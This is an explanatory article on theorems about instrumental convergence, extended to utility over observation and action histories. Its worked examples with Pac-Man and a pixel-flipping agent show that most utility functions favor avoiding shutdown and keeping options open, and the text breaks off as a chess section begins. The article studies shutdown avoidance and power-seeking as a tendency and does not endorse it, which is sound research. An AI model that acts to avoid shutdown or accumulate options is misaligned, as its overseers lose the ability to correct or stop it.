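# Do most goals still favor keeping options open when utility is defined over whole histories?

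## States, histories and the claim about most goals

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many different final goals to favor the same intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee and a program that runs a paperclip factory serve unrelated purposes, but staying in operation helps both, because neither can pursue its purpose once it is destroyed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed that we should expect this tendency in very capable AI systems. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) stated the idea mathematically and proved that in many environments, most ways of rewarding an agent make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open.

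Those theorems concern rewards for states, meaning how the world is at one moment. A goal can also concern a whole history, which is the record of one run of an agent in its environment from the first step to the last. Whether most goals of that kind still favor keeping options open depends on what the record contains. If it contains only what the agent observes, and the goals are otherwise arbitrary, the tendency is far stronger than it was for states. If it also contains the agent's actions, the tendency disappears in the simplest environments. Many cases fall between these two.

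### Agents, environments and what they exchange

In this branch of mathematics, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. At each of T steps, the agent takes an action from a finite set A, and the environment returns an observation from a finite set O. The actions determine the observations in a deterministic environment, but only the probabilities of observations in a stochastic one. A policy is a rule that picks the next action for every possible sequence of past actions and observations.

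A state is a description of the environment at one moment, complete enough that knowing what happened earlier would not help to predict what comes next. In Pac-Man, the state consists of the maze, the remaining dots, and the positions and movements of the ghosts. How the player reached that state does not affect what can happen afterwards. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment in which the agent sees the state itself and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action.

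In most real situations, an agent can't observe the full state of the world. A robot with one camera sees only what is in front of the camera. Turner and Tadepalli give this limit as one of their reasons for extending the 2021 results the following year. Such an agent has only its record to go on, which is one reason to ask about utility over records.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, where an outcome can be whatever we choose to evaluate. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is under that policy. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no available policy has a higher expected utility, and an agent that follows an optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

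### Three things a utility function can grade

The simplest option is to define utility over states. The utility function is then u : S → ℝ, where S is the set of states, and it assigns a real number to each state. For example, someone might want the kitchen to be clean when the guests arrive and not care who cleaned it or when.

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually applies the idea at every step instead of only at the end. A reward function R : S → ℝ assigns a number to each state the agent visits, and the run's value is the sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The whole path affects the total, but only through which states occur and how soon, so visiting two states in a particular order earns nothing extra except through discounting.

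An observation history (OH) is the sequence of everything the agent observes in a run, without its actions. A utility function over OHs is a function u : Oᵀ → ℝ, where Oᵀ is the set of all sequences of T observations. It can depend on every observation and on their order, but not directly on the agent's actions. Similarly, a listener may want to hear a whole song in order without minding whether it comes from a band or a loudspeaker.

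If a pianist wants to have played a song herself, pressing a button on a music player would give her the same sounds but would not meet her goal. Her utility function is defined over action-observation histories (AOHs), which are sequences of both actions and observations, and has the form u : (A × O)ᵀ → ℝ. The essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a person wants to play a great song in its entirety and would not be satisfied by playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

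Conventions for writing histories vary slightly. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) begins and ends each history with an observation, with actions in between. Below, each step is an action followed by an observation. The 2017 paper also defines reward over histories, and describes that definition as non-standard.

Some ordinary goals are about histories. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives the example of an author who hopes that at least one person will read their book in each of the next thousand years. No state of the world at a single moment holds enough information to tell whether the author succeeded, because records of earlier readings may have been lost or forged. The essay calls the object of such a goal a world-trajectory, meaning the way the entire universe plays out. OHs and AOHs are narrower, since they contain only what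 passes between one agent and its environment, but they also allow two runs that end in the same state to differ in utility.

The three kinds of utility function nest inside one another. Any utility function over OHs becomes one over AOHs if it simply ignores the actions:

u(a₁o₁a₂o₂…) = u(o₁o₂…).

Likewise, when the agent sees the state, a utility function over final states can be rewritten as a utility function over observation histories (OHs) that ignores every observation except the last. These conversions don't work in reverse. For example, a function of the sounds alone can't distinguish the pianist from the owner of the music player.

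A utility function over histories takes many more numbers to specify than a reward function over states. For example, if there are two possible observations, two possible actions and ten steps, and the observations are the states, a reward function over states consists of 2 numbers. A utility function over OHs consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers, and one over AOHs consists of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, although a particular environment may make most of those histories impossible.

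The distinction between states and histories depends on how much of the past the description of the state retains. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives the example of a traveler who comes home after a round trip. Strictly speaking, the traveler never returns to the same state, because they are slightly older, have new memories and may be sunburned. If the state includes a complete record of the run, a utility function over states can do everything that one over histories can. So whether a utility function is defined over states or histories matters less than which runs it can value differently.

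### The claim about most goals

Most later writers use Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, which concerns things whose attainment would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates: survival (the most obvious), keeping one's final goals from being altered, acquiring resources and information, improving one's own thinking, and keeping options open.

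*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits Bostrom's statement into two claims. The first is that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The distinction is fair, and the theorems deal with part of it by construction. Their reward function represents everything the agent values, including its scruples, and they concern what is optimal given all those values. They leave open whether the agents that people actually build resemble optimal agents with typical reward functions.

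Turner and colleagues proved their 2021 results for finite MDPs. They consider an agent that can reach one region of the environment only through one action, and a separate region only through another. If relabeling states turns everything the agent could do in the smaller region into part of what it could do in the larger, then entering the larger region is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that, among the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states, at least as many favor the larger region as favor the smaller. A related theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an infinite time. Their optimal policies tend to lead to larger sets of long-run outcomes, and so tend to avoid shutdown, which an MDP often represents as a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, as Turner and colleagues point out, this makes it optimal for most reward functions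 to avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

The results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes. They also require a symmetry between regions, which irregular chance events can break. Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

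Turner and colleagues define "power" as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an optimal agent could do, on average, across many reward functions. Thorstad objects that power in this sense is quite different from disempowering humanity, since an agent might want such power in order to benefit people, save the whales or drink green tea. In the theorems, power-seeking means choosing actions that keep a larger set of outcomes reachable, whether or not anyone else loses as a result.

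### Why it could matter what gets graded

Defining utility over states rules out many goals. Tarsney counts this among the limits of the existing theorems, which assume that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards for separate moments. He instead uses decision trees, diagrams in which each branch is a choice or a chance event and each path ends in an outcome, and he lets the utility function assign any number to each outcome. This setup is more general, but it still requires a decision about when two paths end in the same outcome. Many paths share an outcome if utility is defined over final states, but none do if it is defined over complete AOHs.

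Whether behavior looks wasteful can depend on whether utility is defined over states or histories. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the traveler's location and money count, the trip achieved nothing and cost $150. But if the whole history counts, the traveler may simply like going round in circles, in which case the $150 bought what they wanted.

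One can do the same for any behavior. If a utility function gives 1 to every AOH that contains a chosen sequence of actions and 0 to all the others, that sequence is optimal, whether it is a useful plan, a random series of twitches, or an immediate shutdown. The existence of such functions does not by itself rule out instrumental convergence over histories. Some reward functions over states also make shutdown optimal, such as one that gives the shutdown state the highest reward, yet Turner and colleagues still proved a result about most reward functions. Moving to histories adds both goals that favor shutdown and goals that favor staying on, so one has to count them to learn which are more common.

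### An example with two steps

A very small deterministic environment is enough to do the counting by hand. An agent has a screen in front of it that starts dark. At the first step, the agent chooses to stay on or switch off, and the screen stays dark either way. At the second step, it presses left or right. If the agent is on, the screen then shows L or R to match the button. If it is off, the screen stays dark whichever button it presses.

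| First action | Second action | Observation history | Action-observation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | left | dark, dark | off, dark, left, dark |
| off | right | dark, dark | off, dark, right, dark |
| on | left | dark, L | on, dark, left, L |
| on | right | dark, R | on, dark, right, R |

The option set of a choice is the set of outcomes that remain reachable after it. When outcomes are observation histories (OHs), switching off has one outcome in its option set and staying on has two. When outcomes are action-observation histories (AOHs), each choice has two.

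By convention, every run in the table has the same number of steps, and an agent that has switched off keeps pressing buttons, though the presses have no effect. A modeler could instead end the record when the agent switches off, which would change the list of AOHs. The example is also unusually short, so its last screen identifies the whole OH. After several presses, many different OHs would share the same last screen.

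The optimal first action is the one whose option set contains the history with the highest utility. If a utility function over OHs gives 0.6 to (dark, dark), 0.2 to (dark, L) and 0.9 to (dark, R), the highest utility available is 0.6 after "off" and 0.9 after "on", so the agent stays on and presses right. If the 0.6 and the 0.9 were swapped, switching off would be optimal. A utility function over AOHs assigns four numbers instead of three. It can give 0.95 to switching off and pressing left but only 0.1 to switching off and pressing right, even though the agent sees only a dark screen in both cases.

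## Counting the permuted variants of a utility function

In the two-step example with the dark screen, infinitely many utility functions favor staying on and infinitely many favor switching off, so comparing the two totals doesn't show which choice most functions favor. The theorems use a different count, which starts from a single utility function. We list every way of rearranging its values among the outcomes, then count how many of the resulting functions favor each choice.

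Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified moment from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that these are the only three final outcomes, and that a utility function gives 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. This would be an odd thing to want, but the mathematics allows it, and it makes going left optimal. There are six ways to assign the numbers 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes:

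| Variant | Death | Cherry | Apple | Optimal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Death is the best outcome in two of the variants, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. So two thirds of the variants favor survival, even though the original function favors death.

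The ratio of two to one comes from swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple. In variant 1, swapping death and the cherry gives variant 3, and swapping death and the apple gives variant 6. The same two swaps turn variant 2 into variants 4 and 5. Each variant that favors death therefore leads to two that favor survival, and all four survival variants are different. The general theorem extends this argument to larger sets of options.

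### Orbits and what "most" means

A permutation φ of the outcomes is a rule that sends each outcome to an outcome and never sends two of them to the same place. Applying it to a utility function u produces a permuted variant, written φ·u, in which the outcome φ(o) has the utility that o had before. The orbit of u is the set of all its permuted variants:

orbit(u) = {φ·u : φ is a permutation of the d outcomes}.

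There are d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 permutations of d outcomes. If all the utilities differ, the orbit has d! members, which is why there are six in Pac-Man. Repeated utilities make the orbit smaller. The utilities 10, 0 and 0 have only three distinct arrangements, and a function that gives every outcome the same utility is its own only variant.

Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit, and every orbit is finite, so counting within an orbit always gives a definite answer. Let A and B be two option sets, such as those for going left and going right. Most variants favor B over A by a factor of n if, in every orbit,

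(number of variants that strictly favor B) ≥ n × (number of variants that strictly favor A).

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each variant has one ballot. When n = 1, B may tie in some orbits but can't lose in any, even the orbits of functions designed to make death attractive.

Some permuted variants make left and right equally good. If the utilities are 10, 10 and 0, two of the three arrangements do this, because they give 10 to death and to one of the fruits. The third gives 10 to both fruits, which makes going right strictly better. No arrangement makes death strictly better. The definition compares only the strict preferences, so this orbit satisfies it for any n.

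### Options as vectors, and copies of option sets

The outcomes can be numbered from 1 to d, so that a utility function becomes a list of numbers u = (u₁, …, u_d). An option then becomes a list of probabilities x = (x₁, …, x_d), where x₁ is the probability of outcome 1, and so on. Such a list is an outcome lottery. An outcome that the agent can bring about with certainty is the special case in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The expected utility of an option is

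x·u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d,

and the most that an agent can get from an option set A is the largest of these values, max x·u over all x in A.

Permutations relabel outcomes, so they act on options as well as on utilities. The theorem uses involutions, which are permutations that swap some outcomes in pairs and leave the others where they are. The option set B contains a copy of A if some involution turns A into a subset of B.

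B contains n copies of A if there are n involutions φ₁, …, φₙ such that each φᵢ maps A to a subset Bᵢ of B and leaves every other copy Bⱼ unchanged as a set. In Pac-Man, {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {death}. One involution swaps death with the cherry, the other swaps death with the apple, and each leaves the other fruit unchanged.

The requirement to leave the other copies unchanged prevents double counting. Suppose A = {a₁, a₂} and B = {b₁, b₂, b₃}. The sets {b₁, b₂} and {b₂, b₃} don't count as two copies of A, because any involution that turns A into {b₂, b₃} has to swap b₂ with an element of A, which breaks up {b₁, b₂}. So B contains only one copy of A in the required sense, with one outcome left over.

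Each involution must also map the full option set C onto itself, where C contains everything the agent could choose, including options in neither A nor B. Otherwise, relabeling the outcomes would change which options are available to the agent.

An example shows why this condition is needed. An agent can choose outcome a for certain, outcome b for certain, or a coin flip between a and a third outcome x. The utilities are 10, 8 and 0, in any order. Without the coin flip, a and b would each be best in three of the six variants. With it, a is best in two variants, b is best in three, and the coin flip is best in one (when x has 10, a has 8 and b has 0, the flip is worth 9). The sets {a} and {b} are copies of each other, but swapping a and b turns the coin flip into one between b and x, which is not available. This problem does not arise if every option leads to a single certain outcome, because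 swapping available outcomes leaves the full set unchanged. Lotteries can also differ in ways that no relabeling can match, and the theorem then does not apply.

### The scaling law and its proof

The central result is the scaling law for instrumental convergence. Suppose a finite set of options C includes A and B, and B contains n copies of A through involutions that each map C onto itself. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many variants strictly favor B as strictly favor A, so at least n/(n + 1) of the variants in every orbit weakly favor B.

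Here a variant strictly favors B if B contains an option that is optimal among everything in C and A does not. It weakly prefers B if it does not strictly favor A.

The proof generalizes the swaps in Pac-Man. For any orbit, let W_A be the set of variants that strictly favor A. Applying φᵢ to a variant u in W_A swaps the expected utilities of A and the copy Bᵢ. Since A had an optimal option under u and Bᵢ had none, Bᵢ now has one and A has none, so φᵢ·u strictly favors B. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable when permuting its parameter, here the utility function, can move its choice from A to B in this way.

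Applying φᵢ to every member of W_A produces a set of retargeted variants, φᵢ·W_A. This set is as large as W_A because applying φᵢ again recovers each original. The n involutions give n such sets, and the remaining step is to show that they do not overlap.

In a variant produced by φ₁, the copy B₁ contains an optimal option. The copy B₂ does not, because φ₁ left B₂ unchanged as a set, and nothing in B was optimal before the swap. In a variant produced by φ₂, it is B₂ that contains an optimal option and B₁ that does not. No variant can fit both descriptions, and the same argument works for any other pair. So the orbit contains n separate sets of variants that favor B, each as large as W_A:

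(number favoring B) ≥ |φ₁·W_A| + … + |φₙ·W_A| = n × |W_A|.

So at least n/(n + 1) of the variants with a strict preference favor B. The rest are indifferent, which means they weakly prefer B, so including them cannot lower the fraction.

The factor of two can fail if these sets overlap. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial decision rule for the Pac-Man outcomes in which two different variants that choose death turn into the same variant that chooses survival. Under this rule, at least as many variants choose survival as choose death, but not twice as many.

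Most variants can weakly prefer B to A even when B is rarely optimal. Suppose that A contains 1 outcome, B contains 2, and a third action leads to 97 others, all with different utilities. The best outcome is in A for 1% of variants, in B for 2%, and elsewhere for 97%. So 99% of the variants "weakly prefer" B to A, but B is optimal for only 2%. The bound is most informative when A and B together make up the whole option set, as they do in Pac-Man.

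In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved only the case n = 1, which guarantees at least half of each orbit. They asked whether the tendency would be stronger in an environment with a million suitable involutions than in an environment with one, and the scaling law shows that it would. Their running example is a small environment where an agent can stay forever in a shutdown state or in any of three other states. For agents that maximize average reward, the law raises the guaranteed share of variants that favor avoiding shutdown from one half to three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states makes it optimal to die immediately. They also extend the law to several ways of choosing that do not maximize utility.

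### Why the argument does not need states

The proof uses a finite set of vectors, a list of utilities, and the largest value of x·u. It does not use the number of steps in a run, how one situation leads to the next, or what the agent can see. So Turner and Tadepalli let an outcome be visiting a state, a whole trajectory, or receiving a physical item.

The earlier theorems already had this form. For an agent with rewards for states, each policy produces a vector x of the time the agent can expect to spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is x·r, where r is the list of rewards. The 2021 paper took its vectors from Markov decision processes, but the step that compares two sets of vectors doesn't depend on their source.

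The same comparison can be written as a probability. Let D be a probability distribution over utility functions. The probability that A is optimal relative to the full option set C is

p_D(A ≥ C) = P_{u∼D}( max_{a∈A} a·u ≥ max_{c∈C} c·u ).

This is the probability that, under a utility function drawn from D, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in C. If D gives each of the six Pac-Man variants a probability of 1/6, the result is 1/3 for death and 2/3 for survival.

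The Pac-Man argument still applies when observation histories (OHs) replace the ghost and the fruit. In the screen example, switching off leaves one OH reachable and staying on leaves two. A utility function over OHs also assigns numbers to histories that can't happen in this environment. With three possible observations (dark, L and R) and two steps, there are 9 sequences, of which only 3 are reachable. If all nine utilities differ, the orbit has 9! = 362,880 members. Some permutations move a high utility to an impossible history, where it has no effect on the choice. But each of the three reachable histories is the best reachable one in exactly a third of the orbit, so two thirds of the variants (241,920) favor staying on.

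### The guaranteed bound and the exact share

When every option leads to one certain outcome, the exact share is easy to find. Suppose that A contains N_A outcomes, B contains N_B different ones, the agent has no other options, and every variant has a single best reachable outcome. By symmetry, each reachable outcome is the best one in equally many variants. The share of the orbit that favors B is therefore

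N_B / (N_A + N_B).

The scaling law often guarantees less than this because it includes only whole copies of A. If we divide B into blocks the size of A, each complete block is a copy, so there are n = ⌊N_B/N_A⌋ copies (N_B/N_A rounded down). Any leftover outcomes don't count.

With 3 outcomes against 2, there is one complete block, so the law guarantees a share of only 1/2. If the five utilities are all different, the exact share is 3/5. Each outcome is best in 24 of the 5! = 120 variants, so 72 variants favor the larger set and 48 favor the smaller. The table compares the guaranteed and exact shares in this and a few other cases.

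| Outcomes in A | Outcomes in B | Exact share favoring B | Guaranteed by the scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 (66.67%) | 2/3 (66.67%) |
| 2 | 3 | 3/5 (60%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| 10 | 19 | 19/29 (65.52%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| 3 | 100 | 100/103 (97.09%) | 33/34 (97.06%) |

The two figures agree when N_B is a multiple of N_A. The gap between them can be large when B is slightly less than twice the size of A, but it becomes negligible when B is many times larger. The choice of figure hardly matters for the very large option sets that histories produce.

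Ties for the best outcome change the proportions but do not help the smaller set. If two of the five outcomes share the highest utility, there are ten ways to place that pair. Both are in the larger set in three of these and in the smaller set in one. In the other six, each set contains one of the pair, so neither set is preferred. Strict preferences therefore favor the larger set 3 to 1, compared with 3 to 2 when there is a single best outcome.

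Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, that the fractional factor (here 3/2 instead of 1) holds more generally, including for lotteries and distributions over utility functions. The symmetry argument above covers only outcomes that occur with certainty.

### From a count to a probability

Counting the six variants in the table gives each the same weight, but Turner and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others. Designers usually try to write a good reward function, so they do not pick from an orbit at random. The table therefore doesn't show that a Pac-Man agent has a two-thirds chance of wanting to survive.

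Suppose a design process produces variant 1 (death 10, cherry 5, apple 0) with 90% probability and each of the other five variants with 2% probability. Four of the six variants still favor survival, but the chance of getting one of them is only 8%. The theorem remains true because it counts variants without weighting them by probability.

One can, however, apply the theorem to the design process itself. A distribution over utility functions also has permuted variants, and here each variant puts the 90% on a different one of the six functions. The probability of survival is 96% under four of these six distributions and 8% under the other two. "Most" now means most versions of the process, so one would still need a reason to think the actual process is typical.

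The count does turn into a probability if the distribution over utility functions treats all outcomes alike. The standard example draws each outcome's utility independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Permuting the outcomes then leaves the distribution unchanged, so every variant in a given utility function's orbit is equally likely, and the shares computed above are also probabilities. For Pac-Man with independent uniform utilities, the probability that survival is optimal is exactly 2/3, because the highest of three independent draws is equally likely to be any of them.

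This choice of distribution is a strong additional assumption. A person who wants the cherry will probably also prefer the apple to death, and independent draws do not reflect this. If only some of the variants are allowed, whether the counts still hold depends on which ones remain.

### How POWER differs from an orbit count

Turner and colleagues call their measure of an agent's power POWER, in capitals. It begins with V*_R(s, γ), the highest discounted total reward that an agent can expect when it starts in state s with reward function R and discount rate γ. Averaging this over a distribution D of reward functions gives the average optimal value of the state. POWER adjusts that average in two ways:

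POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

When each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states, reach either in one step and stay there forever, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Suppose instead that the agent can stay put or visit a neighboring state from which it must return immediately. It can then collect a higher reward in the neighboring state only every other step, and its POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches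 1.

The share of Pac-Man variants that favor survival was also 2/3, but that figure measures something different from POWER. POWER averages how much the agent can get, while an orbit count, like the optimality probability, depends only on which choice is better for each function, however small the margin. If the rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the POWER of the state with two choices would be 20/3, but the share of variants would still be 2/3.

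Because of this difference, the two measures can rank states in opposite orders. Suppose there are three equally likely reward functions. One state is worth 9 under the first function and nothing under the other two, while a second state is worth 2 under all three. The first state has the higher average, 3 against 2, but the second is better under two of the three functions. Turner and colleagues describe this as the contrast between a mean and a kind of median. They give an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because going to the state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

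POWER is also defined only relative to a distribution. If the distribution always rewards only the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore use orbits again to say when one state generally has more POWER than another. They prove that if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under at least half of the permuted variants of any bounded distribution.

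## Utility over observation histories makes the tendency very strong

In the two-step example with the dark screen, two thirds of the variants of a utility function over observation histories (OHs) favor staying on if all the utilities differ. Longer runs make the imbalance much larger. If the agent also presses left or right at a third step, there are four OHs after "on" (the screen can show LL, LR, RL or RR) but still only one after "off", because the screen stays dark, so the share that favors staying on rises to 4/5. Each extra step doubles the number of OHs after "on", so in a run of eleven steps the ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

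Having more buttons also helps. Suppose that an agent that stays on has k choices at every later step, and that each choice leads to a different observation. In a run of T steps it can bring about kᵀ⁻¹ different OHs, so the share of variants that favor staying on is

kᵀ⁻¹ / (kᵀ⁻¹ + 1).

This fraction gets close to 1 very quickly, even for modest values of k and T.

### An agent that flips pixels

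Suppose an agent watches a black-and-white image of n × n pixels through a webcam. At each of 50 steps, it picks one pixel to flip between black and white, then sees the new image. If it picks pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", which means that pixel 1 flips and the image then stays the same whatever the agent does. If it picks any other pixel first, it can keep flipping pixels until the end, including pixel 1.

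Let n = 100, so that there are 10,000 pixels, and suppose the agent starts with pixel 2. It then has 49 more choices among 10,000 pixels. Two different sequences of choices always produce different OHs, because at the first step where they differ, they change different pixels of the same image. The number of OHs that remain reachable is therefore

10,000⁴⁹ = (10⁴)⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶.

Starting with pixel 1 leaves exactly one observation history. We can swap it with any of the 10¹⁹⁶ histories available after starting with pixel 2, so the larger option set contains 10¹⁹⁶ copies of the smaller one. By the scaling law, at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the variants of every utility function over observation histories rank starting with pixel 2 at least as high as starting with pixel 1. Written as a decimal, this fraction begins with 196 nines.

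Avoiding pixel 1 is optimal for nearly all the variants, but that doesn't mean pixel 2 is usually the best choice. Pixels 3 to 10,000 each leave 10¹⁹⁶ OHs reachable as well, so if all the utilities differ, pixel 2 is the optimal start for only about one variant in 9,999. Together, the safe starts leave almost 10²⁰⁰ surviving histories reachable, compared with the one that ends in death.

The word "weakly" matters for some utility functions. There are 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible images, so there are 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ sequences of fifty images, and the agent can bring about only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a function gives 1 to a single observation history and 0 to all the rest. Almost every variant assigns the 1 to a sequence that can't happen, so the agent has no reason to prefer any pixel. The agent prefers pixel 1 under exactly one variant and pixel 2 under 10¹⁹⁶, so the ratio is the same as before, but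 strict preferences are rare. If all the utilities differ, the agent strictly prefers one of the two pixels under every variant.

The average gain from surviving is far less extreme than these ratios. With independent random utilities between 0 and 1, the single history after death is worth 1/2 on average. The best of N surviving histories is worth N/(N + 1) on average, which is almost exactly 1 when N is 10¹⁹⁶. So the agent gains about 0.5 on average by surviving, compared with 0.4 if there were only nine surviving histories.

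Survival also needn't serve any purpose we would recognize. With utilities drawn this way, the best surviving history is equally likely to be any of the 10¹⁹⁶ that follow pixel 2, or any of those that follow another safe start. We can therefore predict almost nothing about the agent's behavior except that it will avoid pixel 1. Someone watching the screen would see pixels flicker with no apparent pattern.

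The tendency also depends on how much of the run is left. If the trap were at step 49 instead of step 1, an agent that avoided it would have one choice left, and the ratio would be 10,000 to 1. If the trap were at step 50, the ratio would be 1 to 1, because an agent that died there would have no choices left to lose.

### Losing part of one's control

The trap doesn't have to kill the agent. Suppose that starting with pixel 1 means that the agent can flip only pixel 1 or pixel 2 from then on. It still has 2⁴⁹ OHs available, or about 560 trillion, which sounds like plenty of freedom. But starting with pixel 2 leaves 10¹⁹⁶, and

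10¹⁹⁶ / 2⁴⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹.

The larger option set therefore contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ copies of the smaller one. Rounding 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴ before dividing would give 10¹⁸², several times too many. The division leaves no remainder, so the scaling law gives the exact share if all the utilities differ.

The same calculation works for smaller losses. If starting with pixel 1 leaves the agent with m usable pixels instead of 10,000, the ratio of OHs is (10,000/m)⁴⁹. The table gives this ratio for several values of m and for the original case, in which the agent dies.

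| Pixels the agent can still flip after starting with pixel 1 | Variants favoring pixel 2 for each one favoring pixel 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 10¹⁹⁶ |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ |
| 5,000 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9,000 | 175 |
| 9,999 | 1.005 |

Losing a single pixel hardly matters in a run of 50 steps, where about 50.1% of variants favor keeping it. In a run of 50,000 steps, about 148 variants would favor keeping the pixel for every one that favors losing it. The ratio grows because a restriction that lasts for the whole run removes a small fraction of the agent's choices at every step, and these reductions compound.

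### Scoring only the final image

To compare this with utility over states, we keep the 50 steps but use a four-pixel image (n = 2) to make the counting easier. For utility over OHs, starting with pixel 2 leaves 4⁴⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁹ histories reachable, and starting with pixel 1 leaves one.

Suppose instead that utility depends only on the final image and on whether the agent is alive. This is equivalent to letting the agent stay in its final state forever and maximizing its average reward, since the rewards from the first 49 steps don't affect an average over infinite time. Dying still leads to one outcome. If the agent survives, the four pixels can form 2⁴ = 16 black-and-white patterns, which suggests that 16/17 of the variants should favor survival.

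That figure is too high, because only half of the sixteen images are reachable after 50 steps. The agent flips exactly one pixel at every step, so the number of pixels that differ from the starting image is odd after an odd number of steps and even after an even number. After 50 steps, one reachable image has no differences, six have two, and one has four, which makes eight. The correct share is therefore 8/9 (88.9%) instead of 16/17 (94.1%). An odd number of steps would also give eight images, four that differ in one pixel and four that differ in three. To make all sixteen reachable, the agent would need an action that leaves the image unchanged.

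The correction is small compared with the gap between the two kinds of utility function, and that gap grows with the length of the run. The shares below are for variants in which all the utilities differ.

| Steps | OHs after pixel 2 | Final images after pixel 2 | Share favoring pixel 2, utility over OHs | Share favoring pixel 2, utility over final images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
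| 4 | 64 | 8 | 98.5% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 262,144 | 8 | 99.9996% | 88.9% |
| 50 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 8 | all but about 3 in 10³⁰ | 88.9% |

Each extra step multiplies the number of observation histories by four, but the agent can never reach more than eight final images. By step 50, an average of about 4 × 10²⁸ histories lead to each image, and a utility function over final images assigns the same utility to every history that ends in the same image. The agent can still choose among those histories, but its choice doesn't affect its utility.

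The tendency is much weaker if the agent receives a reward for every image it sees and its utility is the discounted sum of these rewards. All the images count in this additive utility function, including those that appear only after odd numbers of steps, but the reward function consists of just 17 numbers, one for each of the sixteen images a living agent might see and one for the image that a dead agent sees forever. If the dead agent's image has the highest reward, dying yields more reward than surviving at every step, so it is optimal for any positive discount rate and any length of run. When all the rewards differ, this happens in 1/17 of the variants. Death is also optimal in some others, because a living agent has to change the image at every step and can't stay on its favorite. So at least 1 variant in 17 favors death over survival, compared with about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ for arbitrary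 utility over OHs.

The difference arises because an arbitrary utility function over observation histories can give a very high value to one sequence of images and a low value to the same images in a different order. An additive function can't single out a sequence this way, since it builds the value of every sequence from the same few rewards. A surviving agent has so many sequences available that, under an arbitrary utility function, one of them almost always has a higher utility than the death history.

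Utility over states can still produce a very strong tendency when there are many states to reach. In the original image of 10,000 pixels, starting with pixel 2 leaves about 1.5 × 10¹³³ final images reachable after 50 steps. This is far fewer than 10¹⁹⁶, mainly because the final image doesn't show the order in which the agent flipped the pixels, and 49 flips can come in 49! ≈ 6 × 10⁶² orders. But the difference between one exception in 10¹³³ and one in 10¹⁹⁶ hardly matters. Turner and Tadepalli apply similar reasoning to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring rooms full of traps and treasure. They consider an agent that maximizes the reward of the screen at step 1,000. The player can reach many more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so most reward functions over screens favor leaving.

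### Random evaluations in chess

Chess programmers noticed a related effect long before anyone proved these theorems. A traditional chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, based on things like which pieces are left. It then works backward, assuming it will pick the highest score on its own turns and its opponent will pick the lowest. This procedure is called minimax, and its depth is the number of moves it looks ahead, counting both players' moves.

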